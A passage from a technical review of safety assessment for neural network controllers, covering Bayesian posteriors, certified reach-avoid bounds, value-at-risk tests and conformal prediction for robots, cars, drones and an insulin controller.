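HMC is in principle the most faithful of the three methods, but it came second on the roundabout. One roundabout is not enough to rank the methods, though other researchers have seen the same effect on a larger scale and found a cause.

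*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared networks sampled with HMC to networks trained in the ordinary way. On clean test photographs, the HMC version of one image classifier was more accurate by more than five percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

Their simplest explanation uses handwritten digits. The corner pixels of these images are always black, which has a value of zero, so any weight attached to them is multiplied by zero and the training data contain no information about it. The weight's posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and an HMC sample assigns it a random value. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the same weight to zero. This difference has no effect until the input is an image with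 bright corners. The ordinary network then ignores the corners, while the Bayesian one multiplies them by random numbers and passes the result to the next layer.

The same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two pixels that always have the same brightness. Many rougher approximations avoid the problem because they reproduce the prior less faithfully in these directions. Izmailov and colleagues reduced the damage with a new prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training images do not vary.

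There are many directions in which images from clear noon do not vary, so this mechanism may have contributed to HMC's erratic paths on the roundabout. It does not explain why dropout failed in the rain. The rougher methods also have faults, and *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on them. For example, separately trained networks often converge to similar functions, and VI can underestimate the uncertainty between separate regions of data.

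A more basic reason is that even an exact posterior can lead to an unsafe steering command. It correctly summarizes the training data under a given prior and network design, but if those data contain nothing about wet roads, it may spread over six different commands, and the most likely of the six can still take the car off the road. The rule that picks the most likely command also does not account for how bad each mistake would be.

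### Belief and frequency

Suppose an analyst concludes that a controller has a 0.003 probability of steering wrongly at a particular junction, and a fleet of cars will pass that junction 1,000 times. The outcome depends on what kind of probability this is.

If 0.003 is a frequency and the passes are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 passes is $1 - 0.997^{1000}$, or about 95%. But the cars may all run the same fixed network, and 0.003 may measure uncertainty about whether that network is wrong about the junction. In that case, the network fails either on every pass or on none.

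| | 0.003 as a frequency | 0.003 as a belief about one fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 1,000 passes | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 95% | 0.3% |
| Chance that every pass fails | practically zero | 0.3% |
| Chance of a later failure after one safe pass | 95% | zero |

The expected number of failures is the same, so a rate of harm per hour, such as the one in the ISO 21448 formula, does not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to the people who run the fleet, because in the second case a single test drive through the junction would show them whether the network fails there, while in the first they would learn almost nothing from it. Real junctions fall between the two cases, since light and traffic change from one pass to the next and a fixed network may fail only in some conditions.

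A weight posterior yields numbers of the second kind. If $\eta_2$ is 0.997, 0.3% of the posterior probability is on commands other than the one the car follows, and the car follows the same command every time it sees that image. If the controller drew new weights for each image, the 0.3% would be a frequency, but only of unusual commands.

Calibration could connect the two. A controller's beliefs are calibrated if, among many different situations to which it assigns a 0.003 probability of error, it errs in about 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than this, testers need about 1,000 different situations without an error, so driving through the same junction 1,000 times would not be enough. The situations also have to resemble those the car will meet in use, but engineers want the posterior mostly for situations that nobody has tested.

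### Uncertainty as a warning signal

Several teams have since tested uncertainty scores on conditions that differ from the training data. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) is the closest follow-up. They trained DAVE-2, also known as PilotNet, on sunny images from another simulator and then drove it through rain, snow, fog and darkness. A monitor raised an alarm when the uncertainty exceeded a level it rarely reached in sunny driving.

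In the harshest conditions, Monte Carlo dropout with 32 passes per image warned of 96% of the failures, but only 22% of its warnings came before a failure. An ensemble of five separately trained networks, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty, warned of every failure, and 42% of its warnings were correct. An ensemble of 50 networks missed no failures and raised no false alarms. The five-network ensemble was also faster than dropout, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6.

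These are strong results for ensembles, but Grewal and colleagues report each method at the alarm threshold that worked best on these same benchmarks. Failures are also very common in the benchmarks, which inflates the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose a monitor catches every failure and raises a false alarm in one time window out of 1,000. If real failures occur in one window out of a million, only about one warning in 1,000 is genuine.

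*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) tests uncertainty-based braking on a more modern driving system in CARLA. The planner produces 128 candidate paths at each moment, and the car brakes when the speeds of those paths differ too much. On one benchmark, the driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of four to five points between evaluations. On another with denser traffic, it fell from 62.6 to 61.9, because the car had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often. The system also failed to anticipate some dangerous situations, possibly because the training data covered them poorly. All 128 paths come from a single set of weights, so their spread does not reflect a posterior over the weights, and Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric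 uncertainty.

A Bayesian network can also be confident about inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which networks classified the weather in driving images, including kinds of weather absent from training. Every available answer was wrong for those images, yet the entropy of the Bayesian network's predictions clustered around zero, meaning it put nearly all its probability on one wrong answer.

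Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same type of Bayesian network to classify the bend ahead of an autonomous racing car. With seven classes of bend, it was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network. When they merged the classes into left, right and straight, the Bayesian network was right 82.6% of the time and the ordinary one 81.1%, a difference of about three images in a test set of 184. In the car, they installed a third type of network, which can assign belief to sets of classes, and used its uncertainty to reduce speed.

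### Calibration in robot policies

Much of the newest work concerns robot arms controlled by large networks that take camera images and a written instruction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) treats two separately fine-tuned copies of a network as draws from its weight posterior and measures how much their planned movements differ. The paper calls this score well calibrated because tasks with higher uncertainty tend to have lower success rates, with the strength of the rank correlation ranging from 0.44 to 0.71 depending on the network. This is weaker than calibration in the sense above. Doubling every score would leave the rank correlation unchanged, so the correlation cannot show that a score of 0.003 corresponds to three failures in 1,000.

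When used as an alarm during operation, the score reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. In tests that included altered scenes, such as ones with unfamiliar objects in the background, the score did better than detectors that only look for unusual images, which raised many alarms in scenes that were new but harmless.

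Keller and colleagues repeated part of this work in simulation and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two-network score and failure across tasks. Their own score, which measures how far a scene lies from the training examples in a single network's internal representation, reached 0.77. Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82, so the scores mostly reflected which tasks the robot had practised.

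Within a task, the scores were of little use. Keller and colleagues checked how often a starting position that led to failure scored higher than one that led to success. After ten rounds of additional training, this happened 55% of the time with the two-network score and 61% with the best score, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the difficulty is that the robot's results varied between repeated attempts at the same starting position. This accounted for 44% of the variation in success, and no score calculated from the first image could predict it. The limitation is serious for hazard analysis, because the analyst usually already knows which tasks the system was trained for and wants to know which encounters will go wrong.

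Another approach sets the threshold from observed errors instead of the posterior. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a robot that declines to act when its score is too poor. The threshold is chosen so that at most 5% of the actions the robot does carry out violate a constraint. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and stayed below 4.5% with different objects and under two other mild changes. When the noise level exceeded the range used to set the threshold, the rate rose to 8.7%, and with still more noise to 11.2%. *BOKBO* recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range of conditions than expected, which works if the engineers correctly guess which condition will change.

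## Proved lower bounds on the safety of Bayesian models

The safety estimates for the simulated steering network came from sampled runs, so each had a margin of error that more runs could shrink but never remove. Two members of that team, Matthew Wicker and Luca Laurenti, later developed a method that replaces the runs with a proof. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) computes a lower bound on the probability of success, given a mathematical model of the system. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) adds ways to design a controller with the highest possible bound.

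The Bayesian network in this work models a robot's dynamics. Given the robot's current state and a command, it predicts the next state, where a state is a short list of numbers such as position and velocity. The commands come from a separate policy, a fixed rule stored as a lookup table or an ordinary neural network. The weight posterior therefore describes uncertainty about how the robot will respond to a command, rather than about which command to give, as in the steering experiments.

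### Reach-avoid probability

The method needs a goal region $G$, a set of safe states $S$ and a number of time steps $N$. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the robot reaches the goal within $N$ steps and stays in the safe set until then:

$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0) = P\big(x_k \in G \text{ for some } k \le N, \text{ and } x_j \in S \text{ for all } j < k\big).$$

A robot fails the reach-avoid test if it hits a wall or if it stops halfway and waits. One minus the reach-avoid probability can therefore be much larger than the collision probability, which is what a hazard analysis usually needs.

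The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At step $N$, a state has the value 1 if it lies in the goal and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step,

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), D)\,dx'.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ does the same for the safe set. Goal states keep the value 1 and unsafe states get 0. Any other state gets the average value of its possible next states, weighted by the predictive distribution $p$ for the command $\pi_k(x)$. After $N$ backward steps, $V_0(x_0)$ equals the reach-avoid probability.

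This integral has no exact solution for a neural network, and it would have to be evaluated at infinitely many states. Wicker and colleagues handle both problems by computing a lower bound on its value.

### One step of the recursion

They divide the state space into small regions and give each region $q$ a single number $K_k(q)$, which must not exceed $V_k(x)$ for any state $x$ in the region. To find it, they choose a target value $v$ and look for weights that take every state in $q$ to a region worth at least $v$ at the next step. If $H$ is a set of such weights, then

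$$K_k(q) = v\,\eta^{n}\int_{H} p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

The integral is the share of the posterior that lies in $H$. The model also adds random noise to each of the $n$ state variables, and $\eta$ is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within a chosen limit. The weights in $H$ must work for all noise within that limit. A more general version uses several target values and sums their contributions.

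In an invented example, a robot moves on a straight track with a goal between 2 and 4 metres. Region A runs from 0 to 1 metre and region B from 1 to 2 metres, and everything beyond the track is unsafe. The model has one weight $w$, the distance the robot moves per command, and 95% of the posterior lies between 1.1 and 1.9 metres. The noise stays within 0.1 metres with probability 0.99.

At the last step, the goal has the value 1, and A and B have 0. One step earlier, a robot anywhere in B with $w$ in that range ends up between $1 + 1.1 - 0.1 = 2$ metres and $2 + 1.9 + 0.1 = 4$ metres, which is inside the goal. So

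$$K(B) = 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.94.$$

Two steps before the end, a robot in A moves to somewhere between 1 and 3 metres, which is either in B or in the goal. The lower of those two values is 0.94, so

$$K(A) = 0.94 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.88.$$

If the model is right, the robot therefore reaches the goal within two steps from any point in A with a probability of at least 0.88. The true probability under the model is higher, because some moves from A go straight to the goal but are counted as succeeding with a probability of only 0.94, and a weight of 1.05 is counted as a failure in B because it falls short from the edge of the region. Smaller regions give a tighter bound but take longer to compute.

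### Bounding the network's output

A real network has too many weights to work out $H$ by hand. The algorithm samples a setting of the weights from the posterior and widens each weight into an interval, which gives a box of similar networks. It then checks all of these networks at once using interval arithmetic. For example, if an input lies between 1 and 2 and a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, their product lies between 0.4 and 1.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a second box, which contains every next state that any of these networks could predict from any state in the region. If the second box lies entirely in regions with value at least $v$, the algorithm adds the box of weights to $H$.

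This is a convex relaxation. The exact set of possible outputs has a complicated shape, so the algorithm replaces it with a simple convex set, here a box, that is certain to contain it. The check takes about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the network.

Interval arithmetic makes the bounds loose because it treats every quantity as if it were unrelated to the others. For an $x$ between 0 and 1, it puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Wicker and colleagues compared models with one, two and three layers of 12 units that fitted the data about equally well, and the average bound fell from 0.811 to 0.763 and then 0.621. With more posterior samples, the bound for the three-layer model rose to 0.867, at 1.5 times the run time, so the earlier figure of 0.621 was due more to limited computation than to an unsafe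 robot.

### Bounds for a robot among obstacles

The main 2023 experiments use a simulated puck that must slide around obstacles to a goal. The puck's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The dynamics model has one hidden layer of 50 units, and its posterior is sampled with HMC.

The learned policy came from ordinary training, with rewards for progress and penalties for getting close to obstacles. For the synthesised policy, the algorithm tried 100 commands in each region at each step and kept the one with the highest bound.

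| Layout | Policy | Successful simulated runs | Average bound | Regions with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 79% | 0.212 | 64% |
| One obstacle | Synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 81% |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 81% | 0.192 | 48% |
| Three obstacles | Synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 82% | 0.189 | 19% |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91% |

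Choosing commands for their safety bound also improved the robot's performance on the task. This is probably the most useful result for a designer, because it does not depend on the bound being tight. The bounds varied widely between regions, however, which the averages do not show. In the zigzag layout, the learned policy had a bound in only 19% of regions, where it averaged about 0.98.

The 2021 experiments compare bounds and simulations more directly, because both used the same starting states near the goal. For the puck, the success rate over 100 simulated runs rose from 74% to 99% after synthesis, and the bound rose from 0.44 to 0.96. For a simulated hovercraft, every run succeeded both before and after synthesis, while the bound rose from 0.67 to 0.97. A low bound is not evidence of danger. In one layout, the area directly behind an obstacle got a bound of zero even though sampled runs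 from there reached the goal safely.

Even the best of these bounds fall far short of what a hazard analysis needs. A bound of 0.97 allows up to three failures in 100 runs, whereas the hypothetical steering example had about three dangerous errors in 1,000 encounters. Part of the gap comes from setting $\eta = 0.99$ in the experiments. Because the formula counts all noise beyond the limit as a failure, it cannot certify a failure probability below 1% at this setting for any state outside the goal. Raising $\eta$ to 0.999999 would widen the limit from 2.6 to 4.9 standard deviations of the noise, and the robot would have to be safe over that whole range.

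On 90 processor cores, certifying 50 time steps took six hours and synthesis took eight, compared with about ten minutes to train the model and the first policy.

### A more confident posterior gives a higher bound

For the layout with one obstacle, Wicker and colleagues repeated the experiment with VI in place of HMC. The average bound for the learned policy was 0.399, almost twice the 0.212 from HMC. The VI model also had five to ten times less epistemic uncertainty, and they point out that VI tends to underestimate uncertainty.

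The VI policy succeeded slightly more often in simulation, 83% compared with 79%, but this difference is small compared with the doubling of the bound. A posterior concentrated on fewer weight settings leaves less for the algorithm to check, so the bound tends to rise whether or not the concentration is justified. A manufacturer who could choose the inference method after seeing the certificates would have a reason to choose the overconfident one. Synthesis nearly removed the difference in bounds, with averages of 0.762 for VI and 0.789 for HMC.

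### Restricting the weights of a Bayesian controller

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) reject probabilities of this kind as a basis for safety. They argue that a 99.9% guarantee is not enough when millions of cars are on the road, and that finite sampled runs cannot establish safety over unlimited time. They require every possible run to be safe.

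In their setting, the Bayesian network is the controller, and the dynamics are known exactly and contain no noise. Normal distributions have no limits, so a network with normally distributed weights usually has some tiny probability of issuing almost any command, including a disastrous one. Lechner and colleagues therefore look for a safe weight set. They allow each weight to vary by at most $\varepsilon$ around its posterior mean $\mu_i$:

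$$W_\varepsilon = \prod_i\,[\mu_i - \varepsilon,\ \mu_i + \varepsilon].$$

The proof uses a positive invariant, a set of states that a run can never leave. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. From any state in the set, every network with weights in $W_\varepsilon$ must lead to a state that is also in the set. If such a set exists, every step is safe, however long the run.

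To find it, a second neural network learns to classify states as inside or outside. An exact solver then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which some allowed weights lead out. If there is one, the classifier trains on it and the solver tries again. Without this retraining, five of six attempts failed. The largest safe sets, in standard deviations $\sigma$ of the weights, were:

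| System | State variables | First layer fixed | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 2σ in 760 seconds | 0.5σ in 96 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2σ in 40 seconds | 1.5σ in 877 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 2σ in 154 seconds | 1.5σ in 225 seconds |

If the search runs out of time, nothing follows about safety, because the method cannot prove that a weight set is unsafe.

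Under this result, the deployed controller has to discard any weights outside the safe set and draw again, so it no longer follows the posterior. This change is larger than "within two standard deviations" suggests. A single normally distributed weight lies in that range 95% of the time, but the probability that 100 independent weights all do so is just under 1%. The proof then covers less than 1% of the original posterior and gives no information about the rest.

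Discarding weights also affects any warning system that relies on disagreement between networks, like the one that stopped the simulated car. With a limit of 0.5σ, the standard deviation of each weight falls to about 28% of its original value, so the networks will agree more with each other even though the engineers have no more data.

### What each theorem depends on

| | Wicker and colleagues | Lechner and colleagues |
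|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Models the dynamics | Is the controller |
| Dynamics | Learned from data | Known exactly |
| Noise | Normal, with a fixed size | None |
| Weights during a run | New draw at every step | Any values in the safe set |
| Duration | A fixed number of steps | Unlimited |
| Result | Lower bound on a probability | Every run is safe |

Wicker and colleagues state that their bound is valid for one posterior. In the HMC experiments, that posterior consisted of 250 or 500 sampled networks. If the training data, the prior or the approximation is misleading, the theorem still holds for the model, but the robot behaves differently. Suppose the robot on the track was trained on a dry floor but moves only 0.7 metres per command on a wet one. Two commands then take it 1.4 metres, so it misses the goal from any starting point below 0.6 metres, even though the bound is 0.88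 for the whole of region A.

The assumption that weights are drawn anew at every step is easier to overlook. A real robot's dynamics stay the same throughout a run, even if nobody knows them exactly. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by an unknown amount per step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the controller does not correct it. If the model draws a new drift at each step, the drifts partly cancel, and after 50 steps the robot is more than 20 centimetres off course in only 0.5% of runs. If the drift is constant, it adds up, and the probability is 69%. A bound calculated with new draws can therefore be far too optimistic about a constant error. In other cases, such as the track example, it is too pessimistic, because a constant weight would have to be in the right range only once, not twice. The proof by Lechner and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every sequence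 of weights in the safe set, including a constant one.

As with the steering errors, the assumption of a normal distribution matters most in the tails, and disturbances such as a gust of wind or a patch of oil may not follow it. Lechner and colleagues assume no noise, so a single gust could push the system out of the invariant set. In the talk *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner lists a random controller in a random environment as future work.

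Both theorems also assume that the state variables describe everything relevant and that the controller knows their values. The puck receives its exact position and the location of every obstacle. A car must infer these from sensor data, and a pedestrian its detector misses does not appear in the state. This is the most serious restriction for an analysis under ISO 21448, because many of a learned component's functional insufficiencies arise in perception. At best, such a bound could supply the probability of harm when perception works, and the analyst would need separate evidence for the probability that it works.

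### The largest systems

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 intervals per variable, four variables need 160,000 regions and eight need 25.6 billion. Wicker and colleagues applied their method to a 25-dimensional simulated car and a 48-dimensional version of the puck task, but only for a single time step. The bound in 48 dimensions was about 0.5. If the bound were the same at each of 50 steps, the product of the bounds would be about $10^{-15}$.

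Later work has reduced the memory these calculations need. In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) use models in which the noise in each state variable is independent of the noise in the others. They store a separate range of probabilities for each variable instead of one for every pair of regions. This let them certify a system with seven variables over ten steps, with an average bound of 0.952. The calculation used about two million regions and took just under four hours. It needed 2.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with an estimated 70 terabytes for an earlier tool.

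That system was linear, its equations were known, and there were no commands to choose. For a pole balancing on a cart, with four variables and a neural network as the dynamics model, the average lower bound was 0.004. The corresponding upper bound was about 0.76 higher, so the two bounds barely constrained the probability that the pole would stay up. The network was not Bayesian, and a posterior over its weights would have made the calculation harder.

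Other researchers avoid the grid by looking for a certificate, a single function that stays below $V_k$ everywhere. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives general conditions for such functions. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), certificates are hard to construct by hand for non-linear dynamics or neural controllers, and the leading approach is to train a neural network as the certificate and correct it with counterexamples. Lechner and colleagues use a similar method for their invariant sets.

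Another approach drops the posterior and uses recorded transitions to compute a range for each transition probability that holds with a chosen confidence. The ranges depend heavily on the amount of data. In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 widened them significantly and lowered the certified probabilities. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, combine this approach with separate ranges for each variable, which raised the certified probabilities by up to 25 percentage points over an earlier method. Their method needs no prior, but it assumes independent noise and a known limit on how sharply the next state can change when the current state or the command changes, which someone has to justify for a real machine. Their largest test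 system is a planar robot with four state variables, the same number as the puck in 2021.

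## Three neural network controllers assessed without a Bayesian posterior

An analyst can ignore a network's weights and look only at what the controller does. The result doesn't depend on a prior or on how well someone approximated the weight posterior. For the simulated puck, the choice of approximation nearly doubled the safety bound. But the result covers only the quantity that the engineers measured. In the cases below, they measured a car's closest approach to a wall, the error of a drone's motion model, and a risk score for insulin doses.

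### The margin left in each run

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, assessed small neural networks that steer a model racing car round a right-angle bend in a hallway. The networks receive 21 distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner. The safety rule is that the car must keep a minimum distance from the walls. For each simulated run, the team recorded the car's smallest margin above that minimum. The cost $Z$ of a run is this margin with its sign reversed, so $Z = -0.3$ means that the car always had at least 0.3 metres to spare, and a positive $Z$ means that it broke the rule.

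Two measures that are common in finance condense many costs into one number. The value at risk at level $\beta$ is the lowest cost that at least a share $\beta$ of the runs stay at or below:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf\{a : P(Z \le a) \ge \beta\}.$$

The conditional value at risk is, roughly, the average cost of the runs beyond that point:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf_a \left\{ a + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-a,\,0)]}{1-\beta} \right\}.$$

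Suppose ten runs have these invented costs, from best to worst: −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. At a level of 0.8, the value at risk is the eighth cost, −0.3, which appears to leave a safe margin. The conditional value at risk is the average of the last two costs, 0.05, which violates the rule. If the worst run had cost 1.0, the value at risk would still be −0.3, but the conditional value at risk would rise to 0.45.

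The probability of breaking the rule is one in ten in this sample, and neither number measures it. If the worst cost were 0.05, the conditional value at risk would be −0.025, but one run in ten would still break the rule.

To allow for chance in the sample, Cleaveland's team reads the value at risk off at a slightly higher level, $\beta + c$, with

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{\pi^2N^2}{3\delta}}$$

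for $N$ independent runs and confidence $1-\delta$. With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, $c$ is 0.016, so the bound at level 0.9 is the 91.6th percentile of the recorded costs. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The bound on the conditional value at risk also needs a known maximum cost. Its printed formula uses $\beta$ for the size of the tail, contrary to the definition, so anyone who copies it with 0.9 will bound the average of the worst 90% of runs.

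### Rankings that change with the sensor

The team trained six controllers in a simulation with nearly ideal lidar. They then tested the controllers with five readings corrupted in each run, as happens with reflective surfaces, and with a neural network lidar model trained on recordings from the real car. The table shows four of the controllers, with the bounds in metres at level 0.9.

| Controller | Ideal lidar, VaR | Corrupted readings, VaR | Corrupted readings, CVaR | Learned lidar, VaR |
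|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

Controller 1 had the lowest risk of the six with ideal lidar and the highest with the learned lidar. Controller 6 went from second worst to best. With corrupted readings, controller 4 had the best value at risk but only the third-best conditional value at risk, and it fell to fourth with the learned lidar. Here, the worst runs were a better guide than value at risk to how a controller would cope with a new sensor.

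Cleaveland and colleagues treat negative values as a sign that a controller is generally safe. That standard is too weak for a hazard analysis, because a bound of −0.091 at level 0.9 does not cover up to one run in ten. Raising the level to match the 0.0027 of the invented steering example would take about 2.3 million runs with this formula, compared with about 1,100 for a test that requires every run to be free of violations.

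The second system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must return to the right distance from it within a set time whenever it strays. The rankings of its four controllers were much more consistent between a simplified model and a detailed physics simulator. One controller would have passed a check based only on value at risk, which was −8.3 in the simplified model and −6.0 in the detailed one, but its conditional value at risk rose from −5.3 to 8.8.

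The detailed simulator was slow, so the team ran each controller only 300 times. At that sample size, $c$ is 0.16, and the formula requires the 106th percentile, which does not exist. The published values at risk for this simulator therefore cannot be the 95% bounds that the formula defines. A standard bound for a single fixed sample size would have worked, because its correction is only 0.07.

Cleaveland and colleagues also bound how much the risk can grow when the system changes. If the old and new systems receive the same random inputs and their paths never differ by more than $\Delta$, the risk rises by at most $\Delta$. A refined version replaces $\Delta$ with the conditional value at risk of the differences. For controller 6 with the learned lidar, the refined bound on the conditional value at risk was 1.63, while direct simulation gave 0.10. The refined bound also requires runs of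 the new system, which testers could use to estimate the risk directly.

### An interval for a drone's model error

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) measure errors while a 38-gram drone is flying. The drone has to keep its distance from obstacles in a wind that its motion model does not include. Its safety controller uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive at a safe distance and zero at the limit. A hundred times a second, the controller adjusts the drone's intended command only as much as needed to keep this value from falling below zero.

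This works only if the motion model is right, so a neural network learns the difference between modelled and actual acceleration during the flight. The safety controller then has to satisfy its constraint for every acceleration within a distance $D$ of the network's prediction. Conformal prediction determines $D$ from recent errors:

1. Collect measurements that the network has not trained on and calculate its error on each. Nine invented errors, in m/s², are 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.70.
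2. Choose the coverage $1-\alpha$, the probability that the next error will be at most $D$. Pan's team used 60% in simulation.
3. Calculate the rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which is $10 \times 0.6 = 6$ for nine errors.
4. Set $D$ to the error with that rank, 0.30.

The next error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten errors. With probability 6/10 it is one of the six smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.30. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that this result is exact for a finite sample and relies only on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the errors would not change their joint probability distribution.

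The coverage is an average over situations, so an interval could cover 95% of errors in calm air and 20% in gusts and still reach its target overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the coverage in each situation without assumptions about the distribution.

Small samples also limit how low the guaranteed probability of a miss can be. At 90% coverage, $D$ is the largest of the nine errors, 0.70. At 95%, the rank is 10, and $D$ is infinite because there is no tenth error. With $n$ errors, the guaranteed probability cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing one in a million requires at least 999,999 errors.

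### What weighting repairs

A drone's past errors in calm air are not exchangeable with its new errors in a gust. The safety controller can cause the same problem, because a drone that keeps further from an obstacle flies through different air. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes how conformal margins shift the distribution of a robot's paths, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins can invalidate the guarantee that justified them.

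Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight. Suppose each error gets 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, and the three newest of the nine errors are also the three largest, each larger than the one before. The unknown next error gets the largest weight and counts as infinite. The six older errors then carry 47% of the total weight, and the cumulative weight, counted from the smallest error up, first reaches 60% at the eighth-smallest error, so $D$ grows from 0.30 to 0.42.

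The guarantee becomes weaker, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets out:

$$P(\text{next error} \le D) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

In this formula, $Z$ is the sequence of measurements including the next one, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with measurement $i$ and the next one swapped, and $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss is small if measurements unlike the next one get little weight. But nobody knows these distances for a drone in gusty wind, so the guaranteed coverage is 60% minus an unknown amount. Pan and colleagues state their guarantee without subtracting this amount.

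Forgetting old data also rules out very small probabilities of a miss. With a factor of 0.9, the unknown next error has more than 10% of the weight however long the drone flies, so a 90% interval is always infinite. A one-in-a-million probability would need a factor above 0.999999, which means forgetting almost nothing.

### Coverage and safety in flight

The simulations combined three kinds of disturbance with one or several obstacles. The intervals covered the true model error 57% to 82% of the time, against a target of 60%, and the robot never broke its distance rule. Errors outside the intervals probably caused no violations because such an error matters only if the robot is near an obstacle and the error pushes it toward the obstacle.

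These intervals rely on an estimate of the true acceleration from successive measurements. Pan and colleagues also derived a stricter interval that does not need this estimate but assumes limits on how quickly the path and the model error can change. It covered the error 66% to 99% of the time and kept the robot an average of one to three metres from the obstacles, compared with less than 0.8 metres before.

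For the real drone, the team raised the target to 90% and used 120 measurements, about one second of data. Three fans produced a wind of 7.6 m/s. The four learned versions of the controller broke the distance rule for 0.38% to 1.43% of the flight time. Two adaptive controllers with simpler error models broke it for 53% of the time. A cautious controller without a learned model broke it for only 0.06% of the time because it flew further from the obstacles. The learned versions are a large improvement on the other adaptive controllers, but 14 to 51 seconds of violations per hour would be a poor record for a drone that has to stay clear of people.

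The 90% applies to a single time step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that single-step bounds are not enough for a whole path, because errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. Adding up the miss probabilities always gives a valid bound, but at 10% per step and 100 steps per second, the total reaches 100% after a tenth of a second. Guaranteeing a 150-second flight with 99% probability this way would require a miss probability below $7 \times 10^{-7}$ per step. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers* instead assigns one score to each trajectory, which requires at least 99 calibration flights under the same conditions for 99% coverage.

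### A risk score for insulin doses

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an insulin controller on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller reads a glucose sensor and considers several doses. A learned predictor gives each dose a risk score between 0 and 1, meant to reflect the danger of unsafe glucose levels soon afterwards. The controller rules out doses that score above 0.25 and chooses the most valuable of the rest. If every dose scores above 0.25, it chooses the one with the lowest score.

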